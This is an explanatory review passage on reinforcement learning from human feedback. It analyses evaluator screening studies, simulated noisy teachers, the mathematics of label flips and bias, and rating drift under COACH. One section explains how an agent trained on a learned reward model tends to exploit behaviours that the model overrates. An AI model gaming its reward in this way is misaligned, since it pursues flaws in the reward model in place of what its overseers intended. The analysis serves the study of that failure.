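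In Bowling, the two methods' curves are close together. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, more evaluators reached the milestones with GUIDE. Zhang and colleagues do not state the share of evaluators who reached any given threshold.

The averages give a rough estimate of the gap between two curves of success rates, because the area under a curve is the mean and the average vertical gap therefore equals the difference between the means. When GUIDE's mean was 40 points higher, its curve was 40 points higher on average across all thresholds, which corresponds to 20 more evaluators out of 50. A gap that large is hard to explain by who happened to take part, because the 95% band for a whole curve extends only 19 points on each side. This estimate applies to one maze game at its most favourable moment, and the gaps in the other panels may be much smaller.

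The gap between GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER grows from Bowling to the mazes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that GUIDE's robustness scales to more complex tasks. But the gap would also grow if c-Deep TAMER got worse, and they report in CREW that it has trouble with more complex tasks. A c-Deep TAMER agent also depends entirely on its evaluator, while a GUIDE agent has the game's reward as well, so GUIDE's advantage among weak evaluators may not come from better use of their ratings. A curve for DDPG agents, which learn without human feedback, would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

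### Six short tests

Before training any agents, participants took six tests with six trials each. Zhang and colleagues chose abilities that seemed relevant to the games.

| Test | What the participant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball with a target across the screen within 5 seconds | Average distance from the target |
| Reflex | Clicks when the screen turns from yellow to green | Average response time |
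| Theory of behavior | Watches a moving ball for 5 seconds, then predicts where it will be one second after it resumes moving | Average distance from the true position |
| Mental rotation | Finds the one of three pieces that cannot be rotated to match a target | Share correct |
| Mental fitting | Finds the one of three pieces that fits with a target | Share correct |
| Spatial mapping | Watches a video of an agent in a maze with a limited view, then picks the right maze from three | Share correct |

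Six trials give only a coarse measurement. In the three multiple-choice tests, someone who guesses every time gets two right on average and has about a 10% chance of getting four or more. The reflex score excludes failed trials, so it doesn't penalise participants for clicking too early. In the CREW study, which used the same tests, almost everyone did equally well on spatial mapping, and Zhang and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. This is unfortunate because spatial mapping is the test most similar to the evaluator's job in Find Treasure.

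The researchers then compared the 15 highest scorers with all 50 participants. In both studies, the high scorers' agents did better on average. This comparison understates the gap between the high scorers and the other 35 participants, because the 50 include the high scorers. If the high scorers' agents averaged 7 points more than the whole group's, they would average 10 points more than those of the other 35.

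### A correlation of 7.522

For the whole group, Zhang and colleagues report a significant link between test ranking and agent performance. They give the Pearson correlation as 7.522 and the p-value as 0.001. The first figure must be an error. Pearson's correlation between test results $x_i$ and agent scores $y_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}},$$

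and it always lies between −1 and 1.

The 7.522 may be a correlation of 0.7522 with a misplaced decimal point. With 50 people, a correlation that strong has a p-value below one in a billion, so "0.001" would have to mean "less than 0.001". The 7.522 could also be the slope of a regression line, which depends on the units of the scores and can take any value. The CREW analysis used linear regression.

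The p-value gives a better idea of the strength of the link, if it is correct. For $N$ people, it comes from the statistic

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With $N = 50$, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a $t$ of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.45. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.20 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to fairly strong.

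With one session per person, agents' scores mix the evaluator's effect with luck. Even a correlation of 0.45 would help separate the two, because participants took the tests before training began, so their test results can't depend on the random seed or on what the agent happened to find. Any variance in agents' scores that the tests predict must come from lasting differences between people. At 0.45, that is about 20% of the variance ($0.45^2$), and the share due to such differences is probably higher because the tests are imprecise. This is some of the best evidence in GUIDE that evaluators differ in ways that affect their agents.

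The claims about individual tests are less secure. Zhang and colleagues found that mental rotation and mental fitting were the strongest indicators of overall success, and that quick reflexes were associated with good results in Hide-and-Seek. Six tests and three games give 18 possible links, or 28 if overall scores for the tests and the games are included. If there were no real links and all 28 comparisons were independent, one or two would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Correcting for this by dividing 0.05 by 28 gives a stricter threshold of 0.0018, which the overall link narrowly meets with its p-value of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues mention no such correction for the other links.

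The pattern was similar in the CREW study. Better scores on theory of behavior, mental rotation and mental fitting were associated with better agents in Find Treasure, and better reflexes with better agents in Hide-and-Seek. The overall test score was significantly linked to agent performance in only one of the three games, Find Treasure. It was also significantly linked to the total of the three game scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to Find Treasure. They say they "do not draw a general conclusion". These results are useful confirmation if the two studies had different participants, but if the participants were the same people, any chance pattern in their test results would appear in both. The CREW analysis also removed people with extreme test scores, although a screening test is partly meant to identify people with extremely low ones.

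None of this shows that spatial ability itself makes someone a better evaluator. People who concentrate on a dull test may also concentrate on rating an agent, and people who play many video games may be good at both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reflexes matter because faster feedback is more likely to be matched to the action it was meant for. If so, the reflex test would be more useful for setting each person's delay than for rejecting slow participants.

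### What screening would gain

The GUIDE researchers excluded no one for a low score and formed the group of 15 afterwards, so the study shows only what screening might have achieved. If the correlation is 0.45 and test scores and agent scores both follow a bell curve, choosing the 15 best test-takers out of 50 would raise the average agent's score by about half a standard deviation. Roughly half of those 15 would also be among the 15 people with the best agents, compared with 30% of a group chosen at random. Screening would therefore help, but it would still admit several poor evaluators and reject several good ones.

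Screening also takes time. The tests in the CREW study took about ten minutes per person, so testing 50 people takes 500 minutes, while the half-hour training part of the session would take 450 minutes in total for the 15 who pass. A developer could instead use the testing time to collect feedback from about 16 more people. Whether that would be better depends on how the developer uses the extra feedback. With a voting method that Ji and Chen later applied to the GUIDE data, agents did about as well with all 50 evaluators as with the top 15, so screening would gain little if a developer used that method.

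Language-model developers have usually looked at annotators' labels rather than their general abilities, though practice varies. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, filtered workers by agreement. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly did not. The two projects differed in many other ways, so comparing their models would not show the filter's effect.

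This kind of filter has the advantage of testing the job itself. The closest equivalent for GUIDE would be to have candidates rate a few recorded episodes in which the agent clearly searches well or badly. Someone who is good at rotating shapes may still approve of an agent that keeps searching the same area, and these ratings would show that directly.

But agreement is a good standard only if there is a right answer to agree on. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons for consulting annotators. They may stand in for the designers, in which case it makes sense to select people who reproduce the designers' own labels. They may provide evidence about a fact, in which case expertise matters. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, which requires a random or representative sample, and removing people who disagree with the majority would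 defeat the purpose. Selecting for competence is easy to justify in Find Treasure because evaluators there provide evidence about a fact, namely whether the agent finds the treasure in time. Judging whether an answer is offensive may not be a matter of evidence in this sense.

### A rationality test with ten people

The strongest case for screening comes from a very small study. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten university graduates a 20-question test of rational thinking and grouped them by score. The participants then judged twice whether GPT-4 had answered 25 other rationality questions correctly, and the researchers measured consistency as the share of judgements that stayed the same.

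The high scorers repeated 92% of their judgements and the low scorers 45%. The high scorers disagreed with labels written by a PhD student in psychology on 8% of the questions, and the low scorers on 34%. Alsagheer and colleagues conclude that developers should screen evaluators before using their feedback.

The low scorers' 45% consistency is puzzling because flipping a coin on questions with two possible answers would give the same answer twice about half the time. People who are right 66% of the time in both rounds, with independent mistakes, should repeat themselves at least 55% of the time ($0.66^2 + 0.34^2$). The lower figure suggests that something else happened between the rounds, or that the two measures do not cover the same judgements. Alsagheer and colleagues do not give the size of each group, and in one place they call the groups "legal experts" and "general population", which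 doesn't match their description of how they formed the groups.

The test and the task were also nearly the same, so it makes sense that people who solve rationality problems well can tell when GPT-4 has solved one. This supports testing evaluators on material close to what they will judge more than it supports a general test of ability. The researchers did not train a reward model or an agent on the judgements, so the study does not show how much the low scorers' errors would have affected the result of training.

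### Instructions instead of selection

Developers can also try to get better feedback by preparing evaluators, or by using a method that works despite differences between them. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) did both with eight people. Seven rated video clips of Reacher, a robot arm that must move its tip to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward.

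Participants learned in advance what good and bad behaviour looked like. In Hopper, for example, falling over immediately was worst and several hops in a row were best. Participants practised first, and they could replay clips and skip any they felt unsure about. They chose their own rating scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels.

The researchers' method, R4, uses only the order of these levels. At each step of training it takes one clip from each level, predicts the total reward of each clip, and ranks the clips by that prediction. It then minimises

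$$L = \frac{(R_1 - c_1)^2 + (R_2 - c_2)^2 + \dots + (R_n - c_n)^2}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of levels, $c_k$ is the level that the person gave clip $k$, and $R_k$ is the clip's predicted rank. Levels and ranks both count from zero. Suppose a person uses three levels, and the model puts the best clip in the right place but swaps the other two. Two ranks are then wrong by one, and the loss is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3$, or about 0.67. A strict and a generous evaluator who sort the clips into the same groups in the same order give the model exactly the same target, whatever numbers they use.

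For each participant, Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on 100 of that person's ratings, and one agent on each model. They compared R4 with RbRL, an earlier method that sorts predicted rewards into classes with fixed boundaries. On average, R4's agents did much better:

| Task | R4: final return | RbRL: final return |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 |

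The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations, but Kharyal and colleagues do not say which values they were computed from. Their test statistics are consistent with six values per method in Hopper, which matches the number of participants, but only five in Reacher, which had seven participants. If the Hopper values are one per participant, R4 both raised the average and made the result depend less on who gave the ratings. In Reacher, the spread was slightly wider with R4.

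R4 also did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones, even though participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. But results from these eight people are poor evidence of how R4 would work with weak evaluators. Seven listed artificial intelligence or another area of computing as their expertise, and all eight received the same instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the participants' backgrounds.

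## How evaluators' errors pass into the reward model and the agent

Each evaluator in a human study has a different mix of slips, biases and lapses of attention, so it is hard to tell which of these harmed an agent. Many researchers therefore use a simulated teacher, a program that compares clips using a known reward function, with errors added deliberately. They can vary one kind of error while holding everything else fixed, repeat the experiment cheaply, and score the agent with the teacher's own reward function. They can't score an agent this way with a human teacher, because nobody can observe a person's true reward function.

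### Five imperfect teachers

The standard set of simulated teachers comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. They start from an oracle, which always prefers the clip with the higher total true reward, and change one thing at a time. If a clip $A$ has $H$ steps and earns the true reward $r_t(A)$ at step $t$, the teacher prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

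$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta V(A))}{\exp(\beta V(A)) + \exp(\beta V(B))}, \qquad V(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t(A).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher value. At $\beta = 0$, the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of picking the higher-value clip approaches 1. The factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to earlier rewards in the clip, unlike the usual discount factor in reinforcement learning, which gives less weight to later ones. Below, $\gamma = 1$, so $R(A)$ is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in clip $A$.

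| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the probability above | $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Myopic | Always picks the higher $V$, which gives late steps more weight | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | Gives no label if $\max(R(A), R(B)) < \delta$ | $\delta$ adapts to the agent |
| Equal-preference | Gives the label 0.5 if $\lvert R(A) - R(B)\rvert < \delta$ | $\delta$ adapts to the agent |
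| Mistaken | Picks the higher $R$, then flips the label with probability $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |

The threshold $\delta$ is a tenth of the current agent's average reward over a stretch as long as the clip. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step clip, and $\delta$ is 3. The skipping teacher then throws out a pair if both clips earn less than 3, and the equal-preference teacher calls a tie if the clips' rewards differ by less than 3. Neither teacher ever prefers the worse clip.

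The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\beta = 1$, it picks the worse of two clips 27% of the time if their rewards differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5. Lee and colleagues used two walking tasks, where an agent can earn at most 1 per step, and two robot-arm tasks, where it can earn up to 10. The same $\beta$ can therefore make the teacher much noisier in one task than in another.

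### What each error costs

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the first label arrives and reuses old experience, rescoring it whenever the reward model changes. The researchers measured normalised return, the agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

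PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal-preference teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. On Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the skipping and equal-preference teachers trained better agents than the oracle did. The oracle always prefers one clip, even when the two are almost equally good, so the reward model learns a difference that hardly exists.

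Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, later used simulated teachers to train a robot arm to press a button. An algorithm called MRN succeeded in 16.0% of attempts with 10% of labels flipped, and in 2.3% with 15% flipped. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded almost every time. The comparison doesn't include MRN with perfect labels, so the wrong labels may not explain the whole gap between MRN and those agents, but the drop from 16.0% to 2.3% comes from five more wrong labels in every hundred.

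With a stochastic teacher, Cao and colleagues report 71.8%. That figure is for PEBBLE after 300,000 training steps, while the MRN figures are from 500,000 steps, so comparing them can't show which kind of error does more harm.

Cao and colleagues' own method adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the button. With this second source of reward, the success rate was 98.8% at a 10% mistake rate and 46.0% at 15%. GUIDE agents have a similar safeguard because they keep the game's reward alongside the evaluator's ratings.

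*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) proposes scoring behaviour by its similarity to the whole set of preferred clips. Its results were stable as the error rate rose from 0 to 20%, while the results of some competing methods fell by up to 73% on particular datasets. It also cites work in which human labellers disagreed with one another about 25% of the time. If two people make independent random mistakes at rate $\epsilon$, they disagree on a share $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of pairs, so 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each, the rate at which MRN almost stopped working. But people probably disagree mostly about close calls, and errors on those are less harmful than random errors across all pairs.

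Researchers still use modified versions of these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to feedback that approves or rejects one piece of behaviour at a time. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five rules to every comparison, which is probably closer to how a real person judges, and obtains reward models that differ substantially from the oracle's. Because this test applies the rules together, it can't show which of them caused the difference.

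### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose an evaluator would prefer clip A with probability $P$ but presses the wrong key at rate $\epsilon$. The label favours A if they prefer A and press the right key, or prefer B and press the wrong one:

$$q = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon(1-P) = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)P.$$

If the true preference probability $P$ is 0.9 and one label in five is flipped, the preference probability in the labels is $q = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.9 means a reward gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and 0.74 means a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. A reward model trained on many such labels therefore learns less than half the true gap.

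| True gap | $P$ | Gap learned at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Gap learned at $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 4.00 | 0.98 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| 8.00 | 0.9997 | 2.19 | 1.39 |

When $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, $q$ rises with $P$, so most labels still favour the better clip. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 most of them favour the worse clip. Even below 0.5, large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With 20% flips, a gap of 0.5 keeps about 60% of its size and a gap of 8 keeps 17%. At that flip rate, no pair can appear to differ by more than $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however different the clips are.

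If every gap shrank by the same factor, the agent's best behaviour would stay the same. Uneven shrinking makes the labels inconsistent. Suppose A is 2.20 better than B, and B is 2.20 better than C. With 20% of the labels flipped, each of these gaps appears to be about 1.05, which implies that A is 2.09 better than C, but direct comparisons of A with C imply a gap of only 1.34. No reward function fits all three comparisons. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting reward function has gaps of 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64, which are too small for the neighbouring pairs and too large for A and C.

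The ranking can also go wrong if the evaluator compares only some of the pairs. Suppose four clips have true rewards of 0, 2.2, 4.4 and 8. The evaluator compares the clip worth 8 only with the one worth 0, and the labels imply a gap of 1.39. The evaluator also compares 4.4 with 2.2 and 2.2 with 0, and the labels imply a gap of 1.05 for each pair. A reward model that fits these labels gives 1.39 to the best clip and 2.09 to the second best. More labels on the same three pairs would not help, but equally many labels comparing the top two directly would restore the order. In practice, a neural network scores clips from shared features, so a mistake on one pair can also affect the scores of clips that nobody compared.

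A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the shrinking, since $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6$ gives back 0.9. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in this way, by building an assumed error rate into the model's predictions. Lee and colleagues instead softened the labels, replacing 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05, and found little benefit with the mistaken teacher. Softening may keep a reward model from fitting individual mistakes too closely, but it also pulls the average label further towards one half, which shrinks the gaps even more.

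Label flips reduce the information in each label, even when the flip rate is known. For a close pair, a developer needs $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels to estimate the gap as well as with error-free labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 2.8 times at 20%. For a pair with $P = 0.9$, the factor at 20% is about six. This matters most when labels are scarce. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with perfect labels on Walker-walk, a two-legged walking task, and it reached a normalised return of 0.74 with 500 labels but only 0.21 with 50.

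### Noise and bias

The stochastic and mistaken teachers both give wrong labels, but the stochastic teacher does so mostly on closely matched clips. If two clips differ by 0.2, it picks the worse one 45% of the time. If they differ by 5, it does so 0.7% of the time. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases.

The stochastic teacher's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so with enough labels a reward model can recover the true reward gaps between clips. The teacher's errors help with this, because a 55–45 split shows that two clips are close and a 99–1 split shows that they are far apart. The oracle always prefers the better clip, so its labels for a single pair don't show the size of the gap. The mistaken teacher prefers the better clip 90% of the time whatever the gap, so its labels suggest a gap of 2.20 for every pair. These gaps can't all be right, because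 if A is 2.20 better than B and B is 2.20 better than C, then A must be 4.40 better than C.

A flipped label on an obvious pair also has a large effect in training. If the reward model scores A 5 points above B, a label for B pushes the gap down about 148 times as hard as a label for A pushes it up. Even with nine correct labels for every wrong one, training shrinks the gap to 2.20.

So a stochastic teacher mainly increases the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues used limited label budgets, which may explain why this teacher still did harm. Their algorithms also selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and such pairs are often close in quality. On Quadruped-walk, choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties from the equal-preference teacher than other selection methods did, but also to better agents.

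Collecting more labels does not remove a systematic bias. Suppose several evaluators estimate the value of a clip with independent random errors, which have a standard deviation of 1, and a shared bias of 0.5. The expected squared error of their average is

$$0.5^2 + \frac{1}{n},$$

which is 1.25 for one evaluator, 0.35 for ten and 0.26 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.25. One evaluator who judges many similar clips has the same problem, because their slips average out across clips but their bias does not. If an evaluator of the maze game always favours a fast-moving agent, their labels may be perfectly consistent, and a reward model can fit them perfectly by treating speed as part of the goal.

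The myopic teacher is the clearest example of bias in Lee and colleagues' set. It gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about two thirds of the weight. Suppose that in clip A the agent earns 1 per step for the first 25 steps and then nothing, and in clip B it earns nothing for 40 steps and then 1 per step for the last ten. The true totals are 25 for A and 10 for B, but the myopic teacher values A at 0.67 and B at 6.5, so it always prefers B.

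This bias probably matters less in walking tasks, where the end of a clip usually looks like the rest of it, than in a maze, where the agent may find the right corridor early. Biases tied to what happens in a clip can also be harder to detect than random flips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this with a method designed to detect uniform noise.

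### From the reward model to the agent

An agent tends to learn behaviour that the reward model overrates, even if the model's errors average zero across all behaviour. Suppose 100 ways of moving through a maze are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The one with the highest predicted reward is overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 to choose from, it is overrated by about 3.2. An agent trained on these predictions looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so the more behaviour it tries, the more overrated its choice tends to be. A less reliable evaluator usually leaves larger errors in the reward model, and in this example doubling the size of the errors doubles the overrating.

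For language models, the strength of this effect depends on the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. In the form that Liu and colleagues describe, training maximises the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy for a prompt $x$ is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right).$$

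If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, the agent's odds of giving that answer rather than a correctly rated one rise by a factor of $\exp(1/\tau)$, which is 7.4 when $\tau$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\tau$ is 0.1. A larger $\tau$, meaning a stronger penalty, limits the damage from bad labels but also reduces how much the agent can learn from good ones.

The agent also moves on to behaviour that no evaluator has labelled, as in GUIDE's automated phase. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for new labels during training, for instance every 20,000 steps in Walker-walk. If the agent has learned to exploit an error, the next round of clips may show it, and the teacher can mark them down. PEBBLE then uses the updated reward model to relabel all of the agent's past experience, so both corrections and new errors change the rewards for old experience.

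### Better labels and better agents

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a crowd of people with an oracle to test directly whether more accurate evaluators train better agents. A simulated two-legged walker had to learn to stand, walk or run. Labelling took place in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. In each round, 50 people voted on each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority decided the label. In all, 2,033 people took part. Each reward model used 100 of the labelled pairs from each round.

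| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0–190,000 | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The figures are normalised returns, averaged over ten runs. Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels did about equally well while labelling continued. After it stopped, the oracle-trained agents did better, with the largest gap on the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people were less able to guide the agent once it was close to the goal behaviour, and that the resulting reward models did not generalise as well to near-perfect behaviour.

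In the first round, however, human labels were better. The crowd and the oracle judged the same pairs of clips, which showed nearly random movement. After another 20,000 steps of training, agents with human labels had normalised returns of 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for standing, walking and running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 with oracle labels. The labels matched on only 71%, 75% and 58% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the human advantage. The crowd often called a tie, while the oracle never did, even when both clips showed little more than flailing. This fits the good results of the equal-preference teacher on Quadruped-walk. Because every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch, low agreement with the oracle does not necessarily mean a high error rate.

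Agreement among the voters was not a reliable guide either. It was poor in the first round and moderate in the last, just before the human-trained agents fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues also trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random. Training on the highest-agreement pairs gave normalised returns of 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 in the three tasks, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for the random pairs. The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results in every task. Pairs that nearly everyone agrees on may be too easy for the reward model to learn much from, so a developer who keeps only those pairs can lose useful information.

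The oracle's late advantage is partly due to the researchers scoring the agents with the same formula that produced the oracle's labels. Any difference between the formula and people's idea of good walking therefore counted against the crowd. In one example, the agent that people had trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground. The formula would not have lowered its score for this, because it has no penalty for exceeding the target speed, as Cao and colleagues explain.

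An oracle of this kind would be of little use in some other tasks. Metcalf and colleagues warn in their study of dynamics-aware rewards that simulated teachers have trouble with clips of fixed length when every step carries the same penalty. Find Treasure has such a penalty, so every 50-step clip without the treasure scores −50, and an oracle that adds up the game's reward rates good and bad searches equally.

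The crowd's labels are also majority decisions by 50 people. Voting removes much of the random error a single evaluator would have passed on, so these results are weak evidence of how one person would have done.

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) describes an experiment with a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees an item, chooses one action and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next item. The agent had to choose a correct label for each item. When it was unsure, it consulted a simulated expert with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8. In one version, the expert recommended an action and the agent always took it. The recommendation was correct with a probability equal to the expert's accuracy and random otherwise. In the other version, the expert penalised actions it didn't recommend, and less accurate experts imposed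 more penalties by mistake.

The table shows the regret, or the reward lost compared with the best possible choices, for the learning algorithm PPO. Lower is better.

| Dataset and feedback | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious, recommended actions | 111.4 | 134.2 | 175.2 | 136.8 |
| Delicious, penalties | 101.4 | 119.3 | 127.1 | 139.9 |
| Bibtex, recommended actions | 122.8 | 121.2 | 120.9 | 121.8 |
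| Bibtex, penalties | 121.0 | 115.8 | 121.5 | 121.5 |

On Delicious, which has many possible actions, the least accurate expert gave the best results with both kinds of feedback. On Bibtex, the expert's accuracy made little difference compared with the variation between runs. Seraj and colleagues attribute the Delicious result to exploration, because an accurate expert keeps sending the agent to actions already known to be good, while an inaccurate one makes it try others, some of which later prove useful.

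This explanation is more convincing for recommended actions than for penalties, because a random recommendation makes the agent try something new, while a mistaken penalty may only discourage a good choice. Each result comes from five runs. Seraj and colleagues also derive an upper bound on regret that falls as the expert becomes more accurate. The experiments don't contradict this bound, since actual regret can be anywhere below it, but the theory gives no reason to expect a poor expert to do best.

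If lost exploration is the cause, a developer can fix the problem by making the agent explore more, without hiring worse evaluators. The problem may also be smaller in GUIDE, where evaluators rate the agent's actions but don't choose them. An accurate evaluator there can still encourage exploration by giving high ratings for searching new parts of the maze.

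## Turning one evaluator's drifting ratings into short-range comparisons

The simulated teachers in these experiments score every clip with the same reward function, but a person's standards can drift. Ji and Chen try to keep this drift from affecting the reward model with Pref-GUIDE Individual, which compares each rating only with others the same evaluator gave within the same few seconds.

### The same step, rewarded or punished

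MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 for punishment (scolding, a mild electric shock) to 50 for reward (praise, treats). The ratings had no effect on the dog's route, which the researchers had programmed in advance.

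In the third and last episode, every dog took the same "alright" route, a detour around the green squares. Only the first two episodes differed. Some participants had watched a bad dog walk straight through the green squares, some had watched the same detour twice, and some had watched a good dog take the shortest permitted route. These are their ratings of the first step of the last episode:

| Condition | Earlier episodes | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
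|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The improving group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. Here, all three groups rated the same step in the third of three short episodes, so tiredness can't explain why one group tended to reward it and the others to punish it. Ratings varied widely within each group. In the improving group, the mean is well below the median, so some participants must have rated the step much lower than most.

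Each participant saw only one condition, so the experiment does not show one person changing their mind. But as an agent learns, its evaluator's situation shifts from the first row of the table towards the second, so the same behaviour should earn lower ratings.

Ji and Chen checked each person's GUIDE ratings for inconsistency. Each rating belongs to a short trajectory of three consecutive images and the agent's actions. They passed the trajectories through DINO, a pretrained image encoder, and plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, colouring each point by its rating. If an evaluator rated similar behaviour similarly, the colours would form patches. For most evaluators the colours were mixed, and some nearly identical trajectories from different moments had very different ratings.

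The maps are weaker evidence of drift than of inconsistency in general. Random errors would mix the colours too, as would a wrongly matched reaction delay. DINO may also place two maze pictures close together although they differ in a detail that mattered to the evaluator, such as which way the agent was heading. Time could separate these explanations. Suppose a rating is the sum of the trajectory's merit, the evaluator's leniency $b_t$ at that moment, and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the evaluator rates identical behaviour at times $s$ and $t$, the expected squared difference is

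$$2\sigma^2 + (b_t - b_s)^2.$$

The first term is the same whether the ratings are two seconds or five minutes apart, but the second grows with the gap if the evaluator's standard keeps moving in one direction. A plot of squared difference against the gap would show how much of the inconsistency is drift, and so how much a short window could remove.

### COACH: ratings relative to current behaviour

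In formal terms, COACH treats a rating as an estimate of the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from the start.

Suppose an agent at a junction can turn back for a return of 0, take a long way to the treasure for 5, or take a short way for 8. If it nearly always turns back, $V$ is close to 0 and the long way has an advantage of about 5. Once it nearly always takes the short way, $V$ is close to 8 and the long way's advantage is about −3. An evaluator who first praises the long way and later punishes it is therefore correct both times. MacGlashan and colleagues make a similar three-action argument, and point out that animal trainers deliberately reward imperfect behaviour and then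 stop. The short way's advantage also shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, so it is consistent for an evaluator to stop praising a good habit.

The algorithm changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $f$ is the rating and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. If the ratings equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum.

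The dog experiment only partly supports this model. A dog that always takes the same detour has an advantage of zero for its first step, yet the steady group punished that step at least as hard as the degrading group did. These participants may have been comparing the dog with the shortest route, or annoyed that two episodes of feedback had changed nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour compared with the policy the trainer wants, which fits the steady group better.

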